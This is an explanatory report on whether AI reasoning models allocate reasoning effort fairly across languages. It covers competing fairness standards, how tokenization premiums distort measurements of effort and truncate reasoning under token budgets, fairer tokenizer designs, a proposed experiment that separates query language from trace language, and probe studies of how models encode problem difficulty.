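# Whether AI models allocate reasoning effort fairly across languages

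## What fair allocation of reasoning effort could mean

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Reasoning effort is the computation a model uses on a question before answering it. The usual measure is the length of the trace in tokens, the units of text that models read and write, which are often pieces of words. OpenAI tells developers in its guide to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Its customers do not see these tokens but pay for them at the same rate as visible output.

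Longer thinking often raises accuracy. A language model performs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, and each token it writes becomes input for the next. Writing out its reasoning therefore gives the model more computation before it answers and lets it build on intermediate results, catch mistakes and try other approaches. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 25 questions from the OECD's PISA school tests in 43 languages. The model answered 78.9% correctly with reasoning switched off, 93.7% at a low setting and 95.7% at a high setting. The low setting used about 100 more tokens per answer than no reasoning, and the high setting used nearly 600 more than the low one for a gain of two percentage points.

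Accuracy often levels off as reasoning gets longer. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an S-shaped curve for a small mathematics model. Traces below some minimum length almost always fail, accuracy then climbs steeply, and after that extra tokens add little and may even do harm. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) found that accuracy rose more steadily with the compute budget across eight open models, but only with the best strategy for each type of model, which may not be a single longer trace.

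A fixed thinking budget is too large for easy questions and too small for hard ones. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) responded by training a small model to begin each reply by choosing between no thinking, short thinking and long thinking. Varying effort with the question is called adaptive compute, and the large commercial models now have it built in. Anthropic's documentation page *Steering thinking* describes a Claude model that decides for each request whether to think and how much. In the PISA test, GPT-5.1 wrote an average of 49 tokens for the easiest group of questions and 475 for the hardest.

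Developers can control reasoning effort in two ways. An effort setting, which may range from "none" to "max", adjusts how much the model tends to reason. A token budget limits how many tokens the model may use; OpenAI's version covers both the reasoning trace and the visible answer. A model that reaches the limit stops, sometimes before starting the visible answer, but the customer still pays.

An exchange between a user and a model can involve up to three languages: the query language, in which the user asks; the trace language, in which the model reasons; and the answer language, in which it replies. A model may reason in English about a question asked in Swahili, then answer in Swahili. Sapenov and Savelka saw Claude reason partly in Russian about questions in Kazakh. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment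 designed to vary the query and trace languages separately, because their effects can't be separated using a raw token count. A short output may also come from an efficient tokenizer, a hasty answer or a run that hit its limit.

Languages also differ in how much text exists for training models. English and German are high-resource languages, while Swahili is low-resource despite having tens of millions of speakers. If a model sets its own reasoning effort and was trained on far less Swahili than English, the effort it uses may depend on the language as well as the problem.

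### Five standards

Whether a difference in reasoning effort between languages is unfair depends on what should be equal. There are at least five candidates, and researchers often measure one but draw conclusions about another.

The simplest standard is equal tokens, meaning that the same problem gets the same number of tokens in every language. Anyone can check it by counting, and it is neutral because nobody has to decide which languages deserve more. However, the same provision can be unequal when people's needs differ. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the US Supreme Court found "no equality of treatment merely by providing students with the same facilities" when Chinese-speaking pupils in San Francisco could not follow lessons in English. Equal tokens raises a similar difficulty, because most languages need more tokens than English for the same content. The ratio of a language's token count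 to that of English is its tokenization premium. *Mind the Cap* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) limited Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to 256 tokens on grade-school mathematics in Thai, and it solved 6% of the problems. Raising the limit to 652 tokens, in proportion to Thai's premium, increased accuracy by 39 percentage points. The same adjustment to a 1,024-token limit changed almost nothing, so the objection matters most when token limits are tight.

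Equal adjusted trace length is meant to correct this. It requires trace lengths to match after each is divided by the premium of the trace language, so that a model has room for about the same amount of reasoning in every language. But the amount of reasoning is a poor proxy for accuracy and cost, which users care about. Matching it doesn't guarantee equal cost, and accuracy can be equal even when it differs greatly. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares models before and after training to reason in Greek. In one comparison, accuracy was identical, at 72.9%, while the median trace shrank from 1,010 words to 150. On another model family, gpt-oss, the Greek-reasoning version cost more to run than the original, which reasoned in English.

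Another standard, equal responsiveness to difficulty, compares changes in effort rather than its level. If a model doubles its trace when a problem gets harder in English, it should also double it when the problem gets harder in Thai. This gives speakers of every language the main benefit of adaptive compute, which is that hard questions get more thought than easy ones. But a model could meet the standard by responding equally badly in every language, for example by giving every question the same effort. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) reports an exam-style test in which models had to divide one token budget among several questions. They used it largely in the order the questions appeared, with little regard for difficulty or points. Dividing a shared budget is harder than judging a single question, though, and the PISA figures above show that models do react to difficulty one question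 at a time.

Equal accuracy judges fairness by whether answers are equally correct across languages. A user who asks for the right dose of a medicine wants a correct answer, however long the reasoning trace is. The strongest argument against this standard is that a developer can meet it by making results worse for the better-served group, which helps nobody. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, found that this problem, called levelling down, is widespread among methods for making algorithms fair. They propose minimum acceptable rates for every group instead, which raise the worst results without lowering the best.

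Finally, fair allocation could mean equal cost to the user, in money and in waiting time. This would protect people who would otherwise pay more because of their language, sometimes for worse results. In the PISA test, Claude cost 2.22 times as much on Thai as on English and was 5.1 points less accurate. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of 16 African languages, calls for fair pricing on similar grounds. However, if the price per token is the same for everyone, equal cost amounts to equal tokens and has the same defects. If the price varies by language, the provider or its other customers pay for the longer traces, and the longer wait remains.

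### An invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reaches 90% accuracy with 1,000 tokens in language A, while in language B it reaches 70% with 1,000 tokens and 85% with 3,000. The adjusted-length standard also requires the languages' premiums, so assume that A is English, B has a premium of 3, and the model reasons in the language of the question. The last column of the table keeps these assumptions, except that B's accuracy stays at 70% however many tokens the model uses.

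| Standard | B reaches 85% with 3,000 tokens | B stays at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens | 1,000 for each; accuracy 90% and 70% | The same allocation and the same accuracy |
| Equal adjusted trace length | 1,000 for A and 3,000 for B; accuracy 90% and 85% | The same allocation; accuracy 90% and 70% |
| Equal responsiveness | If A's trace doubles on a harder problem, B's must double too, from whatever starting length | The same, although the longer trace gains B nothing |
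| Equal accuracy | More than 3,000 for B if accuracy is still rising, or less than 1,000 for A | Possible only if A falls to 70% |
| Equal cost, one price per token | 1,000 for each; accuracy 90% and 70% | The same allocation and the same accuracy |

No allocation in the middle column satisfies all five standards. Giving each language 1,000 tokens meets the equal-tokens and equal-cost standards but leaves B 20 points behind in accuracy. Giving B 3,000 tokens meets the adjusted-length standard and cuts the gap to 5 points, but costs three times as much. Equal responsiveness is compatible with either allocation, since it doesn't constrain the starting level. If the premium were 1.5, equal adjusted length would give B only 1,500 tokens, and its accuracy would presumably be between 70% and 85%.

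"Equal cost" could mean equal tokens per question or equal tokens per correct answer. At 1,000 tokens per question, a speaker of A uses about 1,110 tokens for each correct answer (1,000 divided by 0.9) and a speaker of B about 1,430. Allowing 3,000 tokens per question in B makes the answers more accurate but raises B's figure to about 3,530. Whether the extra thinking is worthwhile depends on what the answers are for, and a user with a medical question may well judge it differently from one with a crossword clue.

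A provider that cared only about the total number of correct answers would use none of these standards. Wan and colleagues derive the rule for that case: give no tokens to questions that would gain too little for the tokens they need, and spend tokens on the rest until one more would bring the same gain on each. They call that gain the shadow price. When tokens were scarce, this rule raised overall accuracy up to threefold compared with an even split. In the example, the 2,000 extra tokens for B add 0.15 of a correct answer, and B would get them only if no other question in the queue would gain more from them. Wan and colleagues did not study languages. But if some languages need more tokens before accuracy starts to climb, an allocator following this rule would tend to drop questions in those languages first.

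In the right-hand column, more reasoning cannot raise B's accuracy above 70%. The adjusted-length standard then makes its speakers pay three times as much for no gain in accuracy, while the equal-tokens standard, which looked harsh before, no longer lowers their accuracy. Equal accuracy can be reached only by lowering accuracy in the other language, unless someone improves the model itself. Something similar happened in Goyal and Ray's experiment, where Qwen3-8B levelled off at 79.0% in German, 47.1% in Thai and 33.7% in Swahili. Raising the Thai limit from 1,024 tokens to 2,611 made only 3 of 2,000 traces newly correct.

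### Unequal treatment and unequal results

In the example, one could object that the model spends different effort on the same problem depending on the language, which is unequal treatment, or that it gets the problem right more often in one language, which is unequal results. Either can occur without the other. Giving A and B 1,000 tokens each is equal treatment, at least by token count, but produces a 20-point gap in accuracy. Raising B's allocation to 3,000 tokens narrows that gap by treating the languages unequally.

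Computer scientists have formal versions of both ideas. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, wrote theirs for classifiers, programs that sort people into categories, but the definitions carry over by analogy. There is no disparate treatment if a person's group makes no difference to the decision once the other relevant facts are known. For reasoning effort this becomes

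P(effort | problem, language) = P(effort | problem).

Disparate impact means that one group receives the favourable decision more often. Zafar and colleagues argue that this is a misleading test where correct answers exist, and add a third notion, disparate mistreatment, which is present when error rates differ between groups. Its absence would mean

P(wrong answer | language A) = P(wrong answer | language B).

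An accuracy gap between languages on the same set of problems is disparate mistreatment in this sense.

Removing one kind of inequality can create the other. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) argues that it is generally impossible to eliminate both disparate treatment and disparate impact. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) prove that the most accurate way for a classifier to equalise outcomes is to treat groups differently and explicitly. Methods that hide group membership from the classifier rely on proxies. In their simulated hiring data, such a method increased the number of women hired by favouring long hair, but rejected some short-haired women it would otherwise have accepted. A rule that lengthened reasoning traces for non-Latin scripts would make a similar mistake, because it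 would help Thai but miss Swahili, which uses the Latin script.

A difference in reasoning effort between languages can be fair. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) criticises fairness research for habitually equating fairness with identical treatment, and the criticism seems right for languages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, nearly everyone who thinks of fairness as a comparison accepts that like cases deserve like treatment, but they disagree over which cases are alike. Two translations of a problem have the same mathematics, but one may be harder for a given model. If so, a well-behaved adaptive model should put more effort into the harder version.

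The law gives limited guidance. *Article 21* of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on language, but it does not specify whether a shorter reasoning trace would count. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) points out that disparate treatment in American law depends on discriminatory intent. Such intent is hard to attribute to a tokenizer. The technical terms are looser than the legal ones, so a finding of unequal treatment in the technical sense does not establish that anyone has broken a law.

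The philosophers Lazar and Stone, whose view the encyclopedia summarises, offer a more useful test. They argue that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonable loss to the advantaged. If B's speakers are disadvantaged, giving each language 1,000 tokens fails this test as long as 3,000 tokens would raise accuracy in B to 85%, because A loses nothing. If more tokens would not raise B above 70%, the allocation of effort passes, and the complaint is against whoever trained the model.

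An accuracy of 70% in B may be too low for medical advice, however accurate the model is in A. Mittelstadt and colleagues favour minimum rates, which would address this problem. If the minimum were 80% in the original example, the provider would have to spend more than 1,000 tokens on B but could leave A at 90%. If more tokens did not raise accuracy in B to 80%, the provider would have to improve the model or stop offering it for that task in B.

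## How tokenization distorts the measurement of effort

Token counts can be a misleading measure of reasoning effort because a token carries less content in some languages than in others. For example, Claude may have used more tokens on the Thai questions in the PISA test because it reasoned more about them, or because the same reasoning takes more tokens in Thai.

### How a tokenizer splits text

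A tokenizer is a program that converts text into tokens and back. Developers build it before they train the model and rarely change it afterwards, because the model learns its vocabulary token by token.

The most common tokenization method, byte-pair encoding, starts by treating each byte, the unit in which computers store text, as its own token. An English letter takes one byte, while a character in the Hindi or Telugu script takes three. The algorithm counts all pairs of neighbouring tokens in a large sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a planned size, often between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens. The tokenizer then applies the same merges, in the same order, to any new text. If the first merges are t+h and th+e, the word "then" shrinks from four tokens to three (th, e, n) and finally to two (the, n).

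Because the tokenizer merges the most frequent pairs, a sample that is mostly English produces mostly English tokens. Common English words become single tokens, while words in languages that are rarer in the sample stay in fragments. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from GPT-4's original tokenizer. "Have a great day!" takes 5 tokens and its Italian equivalent takes 9. One word for "you" in Shan, a language of Myanmar, takes 9 tokens for a consonant and three marks, while the English word takes one.

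The order of the merges also matters. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (Signe, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of appending Finnish merges to an English list. The tokenizer applies the English merges e+m and m+in first, which breaks up the Finnish word *aikaisemmin* ("earlier"), so it can never form the token for the whole word, even though the vocabulary contains it.

English-heavy training data is only one reason the same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each trained on a single language with matched amounts of text. Token counts for the same content still varied widely. One reason is that most tokenizers never merge across a space, so a language that uses many short words needs at least one token for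 each. Allowing merges across spaces substantially reduced the differences.

### The premium and the adjusted length

A language's tokenization premium, p, is the number of tokens in a set of sentences in that language divided by the number in their English translations, using the same tokenizer for both. A trace of T tokens has an adjusted length of T/p, which estimates how many tokens the same text would take in English.

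A trace's length is adjusted by the token premium of the language the trace is written in, even when the question is in another language. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) puts the Telugu premium at 7.02 on the tokenizer of Qwen2.5, an open Chinese model. Suppose a user asks that model a question in Telugu that would take 100 tokens in English. The question takes about 700 tokens, and the user pays for all of them. If the model then reasons in English for 1,000 tokens, the adjusted trace length is still 1,000, because the Telugu premium affects only the question. Dividing by 7.02 would give 142 and make the model appear to have reasoned far less than it did. That division would be correct only if the trace were in Telugu. When a trace mixes languages, the tokens in each language are divided by that language's premium.

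The premium also depends on the kind of text. Arimbur and colleagues found a premium of 1.72 for general Bengali sentences on o200k, the tokenizer of GPT-4o and GPT-5. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, found 1.56 for Bengali programming lessons, where code and error names stay in English. Their longer lessons had a premium of 1.50, or 1.79 when they kept only the items written mostly in Bengali script. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) found that efficiency rankings barely change between kinds of text, but adjusting a trace also depends on the size of the premium. Mathematical traces are full of digits and symbols that look the same in every language, so a premium measured on ordinary prose is probably too high for them and would make non-English traces look shorter than they are.

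Comparisons within one language avoid this distortion. If a Thai reasoning trace doubles in length when a task gets harder, that ratio is the same whatever Thai's tokenization premium, as long as the model keeps reasoning in Thai. Tokenization therefore affects equal responsiveness to difficulty less than the other standards in the previous section.

### What a token budget cuts off

Suppose the same reasoning takes 720 tokens in one language and 1,800 in another. The second language's premium relative to the first is 1,800/720 = 2.5, and both traces have an adjusted length of 720 tokens. If the provider sets a budget of 1,000 tokens, the first trace finishes with 280 tokens left. The second stops after 1,000 of its 1,800 tokens, or 56% of its length, and if the result comes near the end, the model never reaches it.

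The model completed far less of the reasoning in the second language, where the length adjusted for tokenization was 400, compared with 720 in the first. The raw counts of 1,000 and 720 tokens wrongly suggest that it put 39% more effort into the second language.

If a language needs p times as many tokens as English to express the same content, a budget of B tokens holds as much content as B/p tokens of English. To give the second language as much room as the first, the provider would have to allow 2,500 tokens. Goyal and Ray made this kind of increase for Thai.

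A budget in words would be unequal in a different way, because it would give the most room to languages that pack the most into each word. Arnett and colleagues point out that Eastern Canadian Inuktitut has a single word for "They wanted to catch a walrus". Chinese does not put spaces between words, so its words are also harder to count.

Premiums calculated per word have the same weakness. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) divides the tokens per word in each African language by the tokens per word in English, which gives 2.26 for Zulu and 1.85 for Yoruba on the o200k tokenizer. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) instead compares the total tokens in matching articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. On the same tokenizer, this reverses the order, with 1.62 for Zulu and 3.14 for Yoruba. The two papers use different texts, but the main reason for the reversal is probably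 that Zulu puts into one word what Yoruba spreads over several. Counting bytes is no better, since Shan needs almost four times as many bytes as English for the same content.

The remaining option is for the provider to set a limit in English tokens and multiply it by the token premium of the language the model reasons in. This would prevent the truncation in the example but could use up to 2.5 times as many tokens. The provider would also need to know which language the model will reason in, and some models switch partway. Even then, the adjustment equalises only how much reasoning fits within the limit. A model may take different steps in another language, or stop well before the limit.

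### The premium from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Petrov and colleagues compared 17 tokenizers on about 2,000 sentences in 200 languages. With GPT-4's tokenizer, Portuguese needed the fewest tokens after English, but still 1.48 times as many as English. Arabic needed 3.04 times as many and Shan 15.05 times. Petrov and colleagues pointed out that speakers of languages that need more tokens pay more, wait longer and can fit less text into a model's context window, the limit on how much it can handle at once.

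*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) examined how this affected OpenAI's customers in 22 languages. Telugu and Georgian needed up to five times as many tokens as languages in Latin script. ChatGPT could then handle 4,096 tokens, including its answer. On a news summarisation task, most prompts in Telugu and Amharic left no room for even one worked example, although such examples improved results in most languages where they fitted. This was an early case of a token limit removing content from some languages and not others. The paper also found that the languages with higher costs and worse results were often spoken by people less able to afford the service.

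Newer tokenizers have larger vocabularies and are much fairer to many languages, though not all. Arimbur and colleagues measured the premiums for 25 Indian languages and scripts in November 2026. The table gives some of these premiums, and its last column uses the o200k premium to show how much room a 1,000-token budget leaves for a trace in each language.

| Language | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 (o200k) | Sarvam-30B | English-equivalent room in 1,000 o200k tokens |
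|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 4.43 | 1.57 | 1.31 | 637 |
| Telugu | 8.32 | 7.02 | 1.94 | 1.46 | 515 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.78 | 552 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 9.73 | 5.01 | 1.43 | 200 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 8.93 | 13.72 | 1.81 | 73 |

OpenAI cut Telugu's token premium by more than three quarters between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but Santali's rose slightly. Results for Sarvam-30B, from an Indian company that designs for these languages, show that the Odia and Santali scripts do not inherently carry a high premium. Mizo needs nearly twice as many tokens as English even though it uses the Latin alphabet.

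The script a language is written in can greatly change its token premium. Somide found that Bambara, spoken in West Africa, has a premium of 1.98 on o200k in Latin letters and 8.92 in the N'Ko script. Comparing tokens per word is less of a problem here because the language is the same. Somide also found that the premium for Amharic fell from 7.36 on o200k to 2.47 on Google's Gemma 4, while the premium for N'Ko stayed almost the same. Câmara, who runs a company that develops language models, measured an Amharic premium of 6.8 on o200k and 10.0 on the oldest tokenizer he tested.

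Tokenization also inflates token counts for high-resource languages. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) compares seven tokenizers in current use and finds that French takes 1.31 to 1.58 times as many tokens as English. Chinese ranges from 0.95 to 1.40 times as many, and takes fewer tokens than English on one tokenizer, DeepSeek's. Hindi takes 1.61 times as many on o200k but 4.56 times as many on Qwen3, the model family that Goyal and Ray used. A finding about trace lengths on one model may therefore not carry over to another.

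Raw trace lengths are also hard to compare between models, because tokenizers differ even on English. In Serval's counts, the tokenizer of the fifth-generation Claude models produces about 84,000 tokens for an English text that takes 52,000 to 54,000 on the others. Dividing by the premium does not correct this, because each tokenizer's premium is relative to its own English count. A comparison between Claude and GPT-5 would need a common baseline, such as one tokenizer's count of the same English text.

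The price effects remain large where premiums are high. Arimbur and colleagues estimated that a hypothetical customer-support service handling 100,000 conversations a month on GPT-4o would cost about 57,000 rupees a month in English, 103,000 in Marathi and 284,000 in Odia. The estimate covers only the conversation text and assumes that it carries the same premium as translated sentences. A reasoning trace would add a further premium if it were in Odia, but not if it were in English.

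### Fairer tokenizers

Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, change one step of the usual algorithm. Ordinary byte-pair encoding merges the most frequent pair in the whole sample. Their version works as follows:

1. Measure how well the current tokenizer compresses the same translated text in each language.
2. Pick the language with the worst compression.
3. Find the most frequent pair in that language's part of the sample.
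4. Merge that pair everywhere, in all languages, and start again.

Each new token thus goes to whichever language is furthest behind. The finished tokenizer works exactly like an ordinary one.

They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. Here it applies to the number of tokens each language needs for the same text. In its usual form it is

G = Σ|cᵢ − cⱼ| / (2n²c̄),

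where cᵢ and cⱼ are the token counts of two languages, the sum runs over all pairs in both orders, n is the number of languages and c̄ is the average count. Zero means that every language needs the same number of tokens. The two languages in the budget example, at 720 and 1,800 tokens, have a Gini coefficient of 0.21.

Across 30 languages, the new method reduced the coefficient by 89%, from 0.064 to 0.007, with almost no change in overall compression. With only two languages, those values would correspond to premiums of about 1.29 and 1.03. The ordinary tokenizer in this experiment was therefore already relatively even across languages, so it is unclear how far the method would reduce a premium as high as Odia's on o200k.

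Foroutan and colleagues then trained models with three billion parameters to see whether fairer tokens harmed accuracy. They used a compromise version of their method, which makes half of its merges by the ordinary rule. Average scores rose in 14 of 22 languages and fell in 6, but most of these changes were within the margin of error. These small models often scored barely above chance, such as 33.9% in Hindi, where guessing would give 30.6%, so the test could easily miss harm to more difficult reasoning. The method also needs some parallel text in every language, and it cannot merge across spaces unless developers also change the rule that prevents this.

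Signe and colleagues give each language its own tokenizer within a single model. They train a tokenizer on one language, then continue training it on the next, adding new merges only where the existing tokens are inadequate. They can then extract a 24,000-token vocabulary for any one of 21 languages, or combine several vocabularies. They train the model with different vocabularies so that it can later run with only those it needs.

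Each extracted tokenizer used at most 4% more tokens than one trained on that language alone. Qwen3's tokenizer used 6.3 times as many on Telugu, and Signe and colleagues calculated that a model using it would take about seven times as long to process Telugu text. However, they compared each tokenizer with a dedicated one for the same language, not with one for English. A tokenizer that matches the dedicated one removes the penalty for sharing a vocabulary, but the differences that Arnett and colleagues found between single-language tokenizers remain.

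Neither remedy is easy to apply to an existing model, because the model would have to learn the new tokens. Adding tokens to its current tokenizer helps less. When Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's tokenizer, the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Even if a tokenizer treated every language equally, it would still be unclear whether a model reasons differently because of the question's language or because of the language of its own reasoning trace. Zhu and Wang proposed an experiment in October 2026 to find out. For each of seven languages other than English, it compares four conditions, shown here for Thai.

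| Cell | Query language | Trace language |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Thai | Thai |
| C2 | Thai | English |
| C3 | English | Thai |
| C4 | English | English |

Comparing C2 with C4 shows the effect of asking in Thai rather than English when the model reasons in English, and comparing C1 with C3 shows the same effect when it reasons in Thai. Comparing C3 with C4 shows the effect of reasoning in Thai rather than English on English questions, and comparing C1 with C2 shows it on Thai questions. If a model is told to reason in Thai but reasons in English, the run still counts as Thai reasoning, because dropping such runs would leave only the cases in which the model complied.

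The plan has 240 problems in arithmetic, logic, planning and combining facts. A program generates each problem in an abstract form and then renders it in every language, so the correct answer stays the same. Three open models, each from a different developer, would attempt every problem with three token budgets. The other languages are Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Swahili. Since all seven share the English-only cell, there are 7 × 3 + 1 = 22 language combinations, and 240 × 3 × 3 × 22 = 47,520 planned runs.

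The design counts the tokens in the question, the trace and the answer separately, because a total count mixes several causes together. It reserves a fixed number of tokens for the answer so that a long trace cannot use them up, and it records when a trace hits its limit. Another experiment saves the model's state at the end of a trace and continues it in eight answer languages, which isolates the tokens needed to write the answer.

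The budgets are the same number of tokens in every language, so a trace in Hindi has less room for content than one in English. If accuracy drops between C4 and C3, the model may reason less well in Hindi or may run out of room. Comparing the three budgets helps distinguish these explanations, because a gap that closes as the budget grows suggests a lack of room. The protocol's corrections, tokens per byte and per written character, do not measure content. A researcher could also report trace lengths adjusted by the premiums for the trace languages.

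Zhu and Wang report no results, and none had appeared by early December 2026. They had not yet decided how many problems to use. A preliminary simulation suggested that reliable conclusions might require 2,352 problems instead of 240, which would mean about 466,000 runs.

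## How models judge difficulty and decide how long to think

An adaptive model can give hard questions more thought than easy ones only if something in its computation tracks difficulty. Researchers can look for that signal in open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. If the signal were clear in English but faint in Swahili, the model's effort would probably depend less on difficulty in Swahili than in English.

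### Reading difficulty from a model's activations

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces an activation, a list of numbers (often several thousand) that the next layer takes as input. The activation at the last token of the prompt is a good place to look for information about the question's difficulty, because by then the model has processed the whole question but has not yet generated anything.

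A difficulty probe is a simple formula that predicts from this activation how hard a problem is. Building and testing one takes three steps:

1. Run problems with known difficulty scores through the model and save the activation h at the last prompt token.
2. Find weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b comes close to each difficulty score y. Ridge regression does this by minimising Σ(yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖². The last term keeps the weights small, which discourages the formula from memorising the examples.
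3. Predict the difficulty of new problems and compare the predicted order with the true one. The usual measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 if the orders match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

Researchers deliberately keep the formula simple because a more powerful predictor might compute the difficulty itself. A weighted sum can predict difficulty only if the information is already there in an accessible form.

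Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, fitted such probes to 60 open models, using English problems. Their main test used the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), a set of contests for school students. Its difficulty scores come from item response theory, which estimates how hard each question is from which contestants got it right. The best probe reached a correlation of 0.88 with these scores, and even the smallest models reached about 0.82. On grade-school problems the best correlation was only 0.58, but those difficulty scores were based on the performance of language models rather than people.

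A high correlation does not prove that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, Lugoloobi and Russell added multiples of the probe's weights to a mathematics model's activations while it answered questions, a technique called steering. Steering towards "easy" shortened the answers and raised accuracy, while steering towards "hard" lengthened them and usually lowered accuracy. The signal therefore seems to affect behaviour, although some of the gain came from stopping a fault in which the model sometimes repeated one word until it reached its length limit. They tried steering on only one model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

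Probes may also pick up superficial features of the text. In a follow-up, *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted how hard AMC problems are for students from the words in the problems, without using a language model's activations. These predictions had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 with actual difficulty, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the probes.

### The same problems in 21 languages

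*A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2026) extended the English experiment to 21 languages. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to translate 3,975 AMC problems into 20 languages, including Thai, Telugu and Swahili. For each language, they used about 3,000 problems to fit a probe at every layer of four open models, and about 1,000 to test it. The test problems were the same in every language, so no probe was fitted on a translation of a test problem.

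Each probe was tested on its own language and on the other 20. The table gives average correlations at the best layer for each pair of languages and the average position of that layer.

| Model | Layers | Correlation, same language | Correlation, other languages | Best layer, same language | Best layer, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.822 | 0.783 | 30.1 | 15.7 |
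| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.805 | 0.771 | 22.6 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.797 | 0.761 | 12.1 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.849 | 0.783 | 14.3 | 8.6 |

A probe fitted in one language ranks problems by difficulty in another almost as well as in its own if it uses the right layer, which in LLaMA-3.1-8B is near the middle. When Civelli and colleagues used the late layer that was best for the probe's own language, the correlation in other languages fell by 0.177 on average, to about 0.61. At the layer that transfers best, the same-language correlation was only 0.014 below its peak.

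Civelli and colleagues conclude that a model first forms a language-independent estimate of difficulty and then makes it specific to the language. The three LLaMA models fit this account well. Qwen3-8B fits less well because probes trained and tested on the same language did best at layer 14 of 36, which is not late in the network. The correlation at that layer still dropped by 0.114 when the probe was tested on another language, so the loss does not always come from the last layers.

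The transfer between languages is some evidence that probes don't just track vocabulary, since a probe based on English words would be of little use in Thai. But a probe may still rely on digits and equations, which stay the same in translation. Repeating the test with problems written entirely in words would show how much it does.

Translation quality is a smaller concern. Most languages scored between 0.75 and 0.83 on an automatic quality estimate, but Swahili scored only 0.61. Civelli and colleagues point out that poor translations should have prevented transfer, but it remained strong even in Swahili.

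### What a shared signal leaves open

The difficulty scores describe how hard each problem was for students in the American contest. Every translation keeps the original's score, even though a problem may be much harder in Swahili than in English for a model that understands Swahili poorly. The experiment therefore shows that, in all 21 languages, models can identify which problems students find hard, but it cannot show whether they detect the extra difficulty that a language causes them.

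Rank correlation also ignores the level and spread of the predictions. Suppose a probe predicts difficulties of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 for three English problems, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for their Swahili versions. The rank correlation between the two sets is 1 because the order is the same. But a model that thought at length only when predicted difficulty exceeded 0.4 would do so for two of the problems in English and one in Swahili. If the Swahili predictions were instead 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, the rank correlation would still be 1, but the model would think at length about all three, including the easy one. Shifting the predictions can therefore change how much the model thinks, while compressing them can make its effort depend less on difficulty. One could check for both effects by applying a probe trained on English to Swahili activations and comparing the average and spread of its predictions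 with those for English.

Civelli and colleagues also did not test whether the signal determines how long a model reasons. They did not steer the models, and the three LLaMA models are not reasoning models. Their study leaves open whether a direction found in one language would change behaviour in another.

Lugoloobi and colleagues studied the link between difficulty and reasoning length in English, using GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with low, medium and high reasoning settings. They tested how well the model's activations predicted both difficulty for students and the model's own success rate on the same AMC problems. The correlation was about 0.83 for student difficulty at every setting, but for the model's success rate it fell from 0.58 at the low setting to 0.40 at the high one.

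Lugoloobi and colleagues report that reasoning traces were longer on problems that students find hard, even when the model could solve them reliably. They conclude that trace length follows how hard people find a problem rather than how likely the model is to fail. Longer traces also went with lower success, however, so their evidence does not fully separate the two. If they are right, a model with poor Swahili, for example, would produce a short trace for a question that is easy for any Swahili speaker but hard for the model, even though checking matters most on such questions.

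*XLGoBench* (2026), a set of algorithmic tasks in several languages, tested whether thinking effort explains performance gaps between languages. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, the ranking of languages by effort was not significantly related to their ranking by size of gap. This is some indirect evidence that models do not consistently think longer in languages where they perform worse. For most of the models, however, the comparison measured effort in characters, which hold different amounts of content in different scripts.

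### How a reasoning model stops

Many reasoning models end their thinking by writing a special marker. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including this marker, and the thinking ends when the model generates it. Developers don't have to set the length, because the model learns during training when stopping tends to lead to a correct answer.

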